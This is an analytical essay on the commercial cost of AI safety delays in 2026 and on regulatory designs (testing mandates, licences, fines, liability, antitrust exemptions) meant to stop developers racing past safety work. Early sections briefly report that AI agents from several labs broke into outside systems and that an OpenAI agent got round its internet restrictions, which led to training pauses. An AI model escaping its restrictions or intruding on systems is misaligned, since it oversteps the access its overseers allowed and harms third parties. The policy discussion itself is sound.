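Amodei made a similar distinction in September 2026. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, but his plan required coordination across the industry to limit the speed of progress. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, also reads the company's stock-market prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development by itself. A month after filing the prospectus, however, Anthropic announced a delay that no rival had agreed to match.

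### What delays have cost

It is hard to measure how a delay affects a company's position, because nobody can observe how the company would have done without it. Comparing the company's results with those of earlier months also captures the effects of new products, prices and the season. Comparing it with rivals is little better for 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back that year after their AI agents had broken into outside systems. When competitors slow down together, their ranking may hardly change, even if each would have lost a great deal by slowing alone. Companies may also choose to delay when it would hurt their position least.

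An earlier delay had fewer of these complications. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude. Amodei decided to continue safety testing instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

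Four years later Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. According to Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) exceeded $65 billion at the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's passed $40 billion that month. OpenAI's head start was valuable, but it did not keep the company ahead. Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had launched first, or it might have struggled to serve millions of users with 50 people.

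A delay costs less when the product brings in little money. In July 2025, a week before it planned to release an open-weight model, OpenAI postponed the release to run more safety tests, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported. This was the second postponement, and the model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. Since anyone could download it for free, OpenAI lost few direct sales by waiting, but rival open models had more time to attract users.

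#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 affected its main products. Axios reported in August that the company had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that the pause lasted two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

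OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and gained customers quickly. Astra accounted for about 13% of corporate AI spending soon after the launch, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to figures Mint cites from Ramp, an expense management company. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

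The pause might still have cost OpenAI some sales. At $40 billion a year, the company takes in about $1.5 billion every two weeks. If a new model raises revenue by a tenth, releasing it two weeks late costs about $150 million, plus the later spending of customers who chose a rival in the meantime. OpenAI could easily absorb the $150 million. The lost later spending matters for its position, but there is no sign in the figures after Astra's launch that it was large.

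OpenAI paused more training after an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had planned to release the model in October. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the halt, and a month later thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI's next models appeared.

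Of the 2026 cases, this one looks most like a rival benefiting from a developer's caution, although Anthropic launched its model before OpenAI withdrew its own. The delay therefore did not give Anthropic the lead, but it may have prolonged that lead if GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough to take it back.

Investors do not seem to have lost confidence in OpenAI. In September, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the company was in early talks to raise money at a valuation above $1.2 trillion. By the time Mint published *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In that article, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares until it could make confident safety claims about its models, because public investors might press it to put their expectations ahead of safety. He evidently expects public investors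 to be less patient with delays than OpenAI's current ones.

#### Anthropic's weaker quarter

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks that summer. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when the pause took place. thezvi gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. In October the company's finance chief met major investors to calm their concerns, according to The Information's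 *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

The pause in training was probably not the main cause of the weak quarter. Its effects would appear in later models, and customers already disliked several that Anthropic was selling. thezvi attributes the weak quarter to those models, problems with data retention in Claude Fable, the strength of Astra and perhaps lower use in summer. Growth of 150% a quarter was also unlikely to last long.

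Anthropic's next steps are stronger evidence of competitive pressure. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was thinking of launching a model to counter Astra's momentum. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later. Mint adds that Anthropic was assessing the new model's safety as part of the decision, and Anthropic declined to comment. There is no evidence that it shortened any tests. But if the sources are right, a rival's success influenced when Anthropic released its model, even though it was publicly asking for a slower pace.

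Something similar had happened in June, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published calls for a global slowdown in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

#### Six weeks in a close race

The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is too recent to show up in sales, because a model whose pretraining starts in January will not reach customers for months. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and the effect of that pause on sales will show sooner. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing the effect as "costly delays".

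Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lead at the frontier lasted a median of about seven weeks. A company that would have led for seven weeks leads for only one if it launches six weeks late and its rival releases the next model on schedule. But because the lead changes hands so often, a company that misses its turn may be first again within a few months, if it still has the money, staff and customers to compete.

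A delay of a given length may also set a developer back further than it used to. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before.

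Anthropic is continuing work on a smaller scale, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost ground but far from all of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile. Part of the safety work also protects the company's position. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights and research secrets harder to steal. A thief who copied the weights could hand Anthropic's lead to a rival, so even a purely selfish company might have spent some of those six weeks on security.

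WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. But they were already recovering. Profile gives a price of $73.85 on 25 November, and WPXI's figures imply a close of $91.88 just before the announcement, a rise of 24% in a few days. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were moving sharply for many reasons. At most, the 15.9% rise suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a disaster.

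It is harder to tell whether caution weakened Meta's position. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, the news outlet ETV Bharat reported. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late AI model hardly affects its revenue in the short run, and it loses less by waiting than a company that depends on selling access to its models. Meta was reducing its use of Anthropic's models as its own AI work advanced, according to Inc. Russia, so there is no sign that the delay drove it back to a rival's products.

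### How fast customers leave

Whether a short delay does lasting damage depends largely on how quickly customers switch to the best model. On OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, OpenAI overtook Anthropic within about two weeks of Astra's launch. Large businesses switch more slowly. Mint reports that investors in both companies told Reuters they did not see Astra as an immediate threat to Anthropic, partly because such customers find it hard to leave an established supplier.

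The financial research firm PitchBook reached a similar view in a June 2026 analyst note. It estimated that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the difficulty of switching does not fade in the same way. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is built into many companies' software development and compliance systems, so replacing it involves more than choosing another model. The note predates Astra, but its reasoning fits what happened in September, when developers who could switch easily did so and investors expected large firms to stay.

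Switching costs can reduce or increase what a developer loses by being cautious. They help an incumbent keep its customers when its next model is late, but they hurt a company that enters a new market late, because many customers have already settled on a competitor. Anthropic was a late entrant in 2022 and largely an incumbent by 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

In a draft of its IPO prospectus, Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Safety work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Anthropic also said that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

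The public version in October contained a more direct warning. Anthropic disclosed that it had held back pretraining of a new model for more than a month to improve security. It is unclear whether this is part of the delay that Amodei announced in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company added that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures. In that case, Anthropic's caution would put it at a disadvantage while the public remained exposed to the risks from its rivals.

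Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, since investors may sue over any the company leaves out. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic considers the loss possible, but not how likely or large it is. The company was just as general about the opposite possibility, saying it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems.

Anthropic is under pressure from its computing agreements, which total up to $807 billion over the next ten years, according to a tally cited by The Indian Express, though some are conditional. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so a delay that reduces sales would leave its bills much the same. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, so it could survive a weak quarter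 or a six-week delay without running out of money.

Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's advisers and existing investors say slower releases would not greatly affect the company's finances, because models already on sale bring in much of the revenue. They were about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in saying so. Their claim is also in tension with the company's statement that revenue depends on new models. Both could be true over different periods, since existing models may sustain revenue for a few months but not for a year in which rivals release several better ones.

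thezvi finds a stronger statement of competitive pressure elsewhere in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build its own successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei wants the law to set speed limits on the same activity.

### Growth with a cautious reputation

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that caution and commercial success can go together. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. By September it had more than 11,900 customers each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950, according to The Indian Express. Customers it already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as a group, including those who cut back or left.

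Dario Amodei attributes Anthropic's success partly to safety. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) instead credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and warns that the lead could be fleeting. PitchBook credits Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A careless company with the same tool and sales strategy might have grown just as fast.

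Customers quickly punish some safety failures that they notice themselves. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter them and agree with almost anything. Altman promised fixes within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A bank benefits directly from buying a reliable model, but it gains little from tests of whether that model could help a stranger build a weapon. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Wang and Soni, but there is no public breakdown of how much of that work its customers would have paid for.

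The spread of safety frameworks is Amodei's main example of a "race to the top". Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar ones. Meta followed 17 months after Anthropic. If the lead lasts about seven weeks, it would change about ten times in those 17 months.

Meta had a reason besides competition to follow Anthropic. Anthropic had given other companies an example to copy, but governments set the deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its own that month.

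Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to push others to raise their safety standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi sees this as an objection to the strategy because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, so the public gets a faster race and inadequate safety practices.

Embedded evaluators are the most recent practice to spread this way. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment in September 2026. According to thezvi, both companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access of an employee, because that would be expensive and inconvenient and would put trade secrets at risk.

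## How could a binding rule remove the advantage?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how much their embedded evaluators may see, and either company could remove them at any time. A law would take that decision away from the companies. But it would remove the advantage of skipping safety work only if it covered the right companies, required enough of them, and made a violation cost more than it earned.

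The two-firm example based on Choi and colleagues' model illustrates these conditions with numbers. One unit is what a monopolist with a safe product earns in one period. Without a law, both firms release early, although each would earn more if both spent the first period testing. The table below adds the case where a law requires them to test during that period.

| | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | Expected external harm |
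|---|---|---|---|
| No law, both release early | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Both must test first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Only A must test first | 0.296 | 0.544 | 1.16 |

A law that binds both firms gives each a payoff of 0.44. It helps a cautious firm most, because a firm that would have tested anyway no longer risks getting 0.296 when its rival releases early. Both have reason to support the law, even though it forbids what each would otherwise choose.

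If the law binds only A, A is worse off than with no law, because B releases alone and keeps 70% of the later market. The public gains nothing either, because B serves all the customers in the first period instead of half of them, so the expected harm is the same. In practice, B might not have enough processors to serve everyone, and the harm would then fall somewhat.

### How large the penalty must be

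A firm that breaks the law by not testing gains 0.104 if its rival obeys (0.544 instead of 0.44) and 0.124 if its rival also breaks the law (0.42 instead of 0.296). An expected fine above 0.124 therefore makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the expected fine is between 0.104 and 0.124, each firm obeys only if it expects the other to obey.

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the violation. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 0.124 / 0.25 = 0.496, or about half of a monopolist's profit for the period. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 1.24 times that profit. For a product that would earn a monopolist $2 billion in the period, these fines are about $1 billion and $2.5 billion.

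The fine also has to rise with the gain from releasing early, because a firm can accept any fine smaller than that gain and still come out ahead. If the first mover kept 90% of the later market instead of 70%, the expected fine would have to exceed 0.268, more than twice the amount needed at 70%. A fixed fine deters less as the market grows, whereas a fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the market.

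A large fine does not help if the required tests are poor. Suppose they catch only half of the unsafe products, with the other values unchanged. By the paper's formulas, each firm then earns about 0.15 if both test first, because it still releases some unsafe products and pays for part of the damage. The law costs each firm almost two thirds of its profit and lowers the external harm by only about a third. Firms also have more to gain by breaking the law, so the expected fine has to exceed 0.385 to deter them.

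In this example, the law with poor tests does more harm than good. It prevents total damage worth 0.7, but the firms lose 0.84 in earnings from safe products and customers lose a period of use. If an unsafe product could do far more damage than the 10 units assumed here, even a poor test would be worth the delay.

### What each instrument does to the advantage

A required testing period takes away the head start because no firm can use the time to win customers. But the regulator still has to find out who skipped the tests, and an untested product may look just like one that passed. A licence deals with this by requiring the developer to show its results before release, so the regulator doesn't have to search for violations among products already on sale. The regulator does need staff who can judge the results, and a slow licensing office delays good products along with bad ones.

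The threat of losing a licence can deter violations more strongly than a fine. Suppose the regulator bans any firm it catches skipping the tests from selling anything in the second period. In the two-firm example, testing is then the better choice for both firms once the regulator catches about one violation in five. At the same detection rate, a fine would have to exceed 0.62 to have this effect. The ban works because the offender loses its later profits and its law-abiding rival gains its customers. A real regulator might hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people depend on, and a developer that expects it to hesitate will not take the threat seriously.

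A duty to disclose test results leaves every firm free to release early, so it affects the advantage only through how people respond to the results. In the two-firm example, testing would become the better choice whatever the rival did only if customers valued it enough to push the first mover's later share from 70% to below about 53%. Disclosure can have a larger effect where a firm would wait if it knew its rival was waiting. It also supports the other instruments, since regulators, courts and insurers can't punish omissions they don't know about.

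None of this affects the research race inside the companies. Amodei proposes to address that race with a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. Suppose a new model speeds up research by half. A developer that waits 14 days to use it falls seven days' work, at the old speed, behind a rival that starts at once. After four generations of models, it has lost 28 days. If both have to wait, neither gains on the other. As models become more useful, developers lose more by waiting and gain more by cheating.

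#### Liability and insurance

Liability lets firms choose when to release but makes them pay for more of the damage. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a firm should pay. A firm with no competitors weighs its profit of 1 from a safe product against its liability L for an unsafe one. For society, a safe product is worth the firm's profit plus the customers' gain C, and an unsafe one causes total damage D. The firm's choice matches what is best for society when L = D/(1 + C). The firm should pay less than the full damage because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

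If the total damage is 10 and customers gain 1.38 for every 1 of profit, the formula gives a liability of 10/2.38, or 4.2. The two-firm example uses this liability, and the firms still race. So a liability that is right for a single firm does not stop two firms from releasing too early, because each still wants the larger share of the later market.

Raising the liability above 5.44 would stop the race, but it would also make a developer without close rivals too cautious. At a liability of 4.2, such a developer immediately releases any product with less than a 19.2% chance of being unsafe, which is also the best threshold for society. At 5.44, it holds back any product with more than a 15.5% chance of being unsafe.

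Liability also deters a firm less if the firm can't pay it in full. If a developer's assets are worth only 2, a liability of 4.2 deters it no more than a liability of 2 would. It then expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by releasing alone in the first period, whereas a developer that could pay in full would expect to lose 0.04. A young company with few assets is in this position, and a catastrophe could put any company in it.

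Compulsory insurance makes an insurer, which has more money than the developer, responsible for paying damages. If the insurer can tell tested products from untested ones, it will charge less for the tested ones, so a developer that skips the tests immediately pays a higher premium. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges both the same, and skipping the tests still saves time. Insurers also limit what they will pay out, which leaves the largest disasters uncovered. Even perfect insurance, like perfect liability, doesn't take away the market share a developer gains by releasing sooner.

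Choi and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking the reward for being first as a second step. They suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product. They also want academic researchers to have more computing power and data, to make AI systems less alike. But they concede that governments may have little influence over these things, and that direct rules based on risk may then be justified, citing the European Union's AI Act. They also cite a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which a tax on expected harm falls short because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the danger. Those economists instead propose regulating in two stages, first experiments and then public release.

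### Rules that make things worse

In Han and colleagues' 2020 model of a race, careful developers can give up some of their own speed to try to influence the others. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Slowing a rival differs from a government fine but has the same purpose.

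This kind of punishment can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. If it is strong enough to stop both, the unsafe developer can no longer reach the prize. Precautions then spread wherever they make developers better off as a group. If skipping precautions makes developers 50% faster, precautions spread once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, compared with 78% without the punishment.

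Cheap and effective punishment also stops developers from taking risks that are worth taking. If the chance of disaster is only 20%, two fast developers in the same example expect to earn 0.6 each, while two careful ones expect 0.5 each. Forcing both to take every precaution would cost each a sixth of its expected earnings. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In their simulations, rewards don't have this effect, but where private and common interests conflict, rewards reduce unsafe behaviour less than punishment does unless they are both large and very efficient. Careful developers that give no rewards also do better than those that pay for them, so few keep paying.

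They recommend favoring rewards while nobody knows how large the risk is, and strong sanctions where it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Their model counts only the developers' own earnings, so a 20% chance of a disaster that also hurts bystanders could still justify a rule that the developers would experience as over-regulation. The result is a stronger argument against applying the strictest rule to every AI model than against applying it to the most dangerous ones.

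#### A weak standard on the wrong firm

A safety standard can even make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a use such as healthcare. The developer first invests in safety and performance. The specialist then adds to both, sells the product and shares the revenue with the developer. The law can set a minimum level of safety for either firm's work or for both.

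An example with the same structure, but without performance, shows what can go wrong. Each point of safety brings in revenue of 1, which two firms split equally, and adding x points costs a firm x²/200. Without a law, each firm adds points until the next one would cost more than the 0.5 it earns. Each firm therefore adds 50 points, and the product ends up with 100.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the finished product's safety to at least 80. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 80, so it adds nothing. It loses 10 in revenue but saves 12.5 in costs. The specialist has to do all the work and stops at the legal minimum. The standard therefore lowers safety from 100 to 80, even though the product already exceeded it.

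| What the law requires | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 80 from the finished product | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 from the developer, 80 from the finished product | 10 | 70 | 80 | 39.5 | 15.5 |
| 75 from the developer | 75 | 50 | 125 | 34.4 | 50 |
| 75 from the developer, 150 from the finished product | 75 | 75 | 150 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

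Binding both firms is not enough if the developer's minimum is very low (third row of figures). Binding only the developer raises safety but lowers its profit, because the specialist benefits without doing more. With adequate standards for both, safety rises by half and each firm earns more than it did without a law. Each had been holding back because the other would collect half the revenue from its work. Under the law, the developer can count on the specialist to contribute too, much as hockey players could count on their opponents to wear helmets under the helmet rule.

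Laufer and colleagues prove that this backfiring can occur for a broad class of costs, whenever the market already leads the firms to invest in both safety and performance. So a weak law could displace safety work that customers already pay for, such as making a medical chatbot more accurate, but it can't reduce safety work where firms would do none voluntarily.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

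Developers could in principle write the rule themselves. In the two-firm example, each would gain 0.02 if both agreed to test first. But either could then gain 0.104 by breaking the agreement, and no regulator would fine it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

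Public appeals have not overcome this pressure. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called on all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that no company paused, and argues that none could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wants several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others have stopped. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

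Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose work Felstead describes, have designed a scheme of this sort. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models once they are notified. They resume when they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

#### The antitrust problem

Such a scheme may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products.

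The companies' legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure, because there is then no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Commitments, notices to competitors and penalties for leaving make a pause more likely to hold, but in court they would also be evidence that the companies had made an agreement.

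A safety motive may not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

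On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies made an illegal deal when their leaders publicly agreed with Amodei, and that a slowdown would give paying customers less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Public support for an essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the case shows that even talk of coordination can quickly get developers sued.

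*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown, warns that existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection and recommends involving the government. It also lists risks outside antitrust law, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

Fear of antitrust law affects smaller forms of cooperation too. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how developers respond to Chinese companies that copy American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that its members had been careful even in discussing how to recognise distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Federal agencies made the uncertainty worse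 in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Getting the agencies' opinion on a particular project often takes months.

Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for companies that would rather not cooperate. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Altman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to give the public more confidence in its safety. A company can run longer tests or take other steps on its own without waiting for either, but it is then the only one to bear the competitive disadvantage.

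Companies can also make promises to the government instead of to one another. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them keeps whatever it gains.

A binding law avoids most of the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop when their models reached certain capabilities, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with competitors. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

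#### The exemption proposed by Banks and Schiff

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a more limited change in July 2026. Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers much more. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, development, use or release of AI to reduce those risks. They include help with building biological or cyber weapons, the loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such dangers more likely.

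Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, explaining the risk and how far the restriction goes, but the bill doesn't require them to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving anything else. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance because it let a less careful developer take the lead.

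The "exclusive purpose" test might be hard to pass. Amodei has argued that coordinated pacing would spare developers a loss of commercial advantage, and a plaintiff could quote him as evidence that they had a second purpose. The test is also the main protection against abuse, because the bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies to the exchange of information and is not repeated for agreements to delay. The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn what the large companies had agreed. A Just Security article calls abuse highly unlikely given all the safeguards, but its authors' institute advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

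AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Even a generous exemption would only permit companies to cooperate. With the legal risk gone, they could write contracts that penalize members for breaking the agreement, but they could not bind a developer that refused to sign.

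## Have rules reduced corner-cutting in other industries?

The American chemical industry has tried cooperating on safety without penalties. In October 1989, its main trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes for its members. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public held it against the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A careful company could not repair that reputation alone, so it had reason to want its competitors to improve.

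Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it restricts penalties among competitors.

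King and Lenox tested whether the programme's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. About 1,500 firms owned these plants, and 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990.

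Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress, although non-members were making progress too.

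Polluters that joined Responsible Care benefited from the programme's reputation, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they had done the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such collective-action problems in Responsible Care in Australia.

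King and Lenox mention that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who followed chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, they found that members had fewer accidents. Companies may have used the programme's advice where it saved them money, such as by preventing explosions at their own plants, and ignored it where the harm fell mostly on neighbours, as with routine emissions.

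The industry changed the programme after the first results. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. King and Lenox's findings therefore apply to the earlier version, in which companies graded themselves, as they do under most AI safety frameworks.

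Self-regulation seems to have done better in nuclear power. American operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could report a bad operator to the federal regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had done this twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But there were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less with each other, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all the difference.

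### Customers who want a lenient inspector

Binding rules can fail when the people who check compliance compete for the business of those they check. New York State requires cars to have regular emissions tests at private garages it licenses. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver may spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs, which makes a loyal customer worth far more than the test fee.

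In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They found that drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. They also compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage.

Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each new rival, garages passed a little more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times this effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that without nearby competition the garages would have failed at least 39,000 more cars in the four years.

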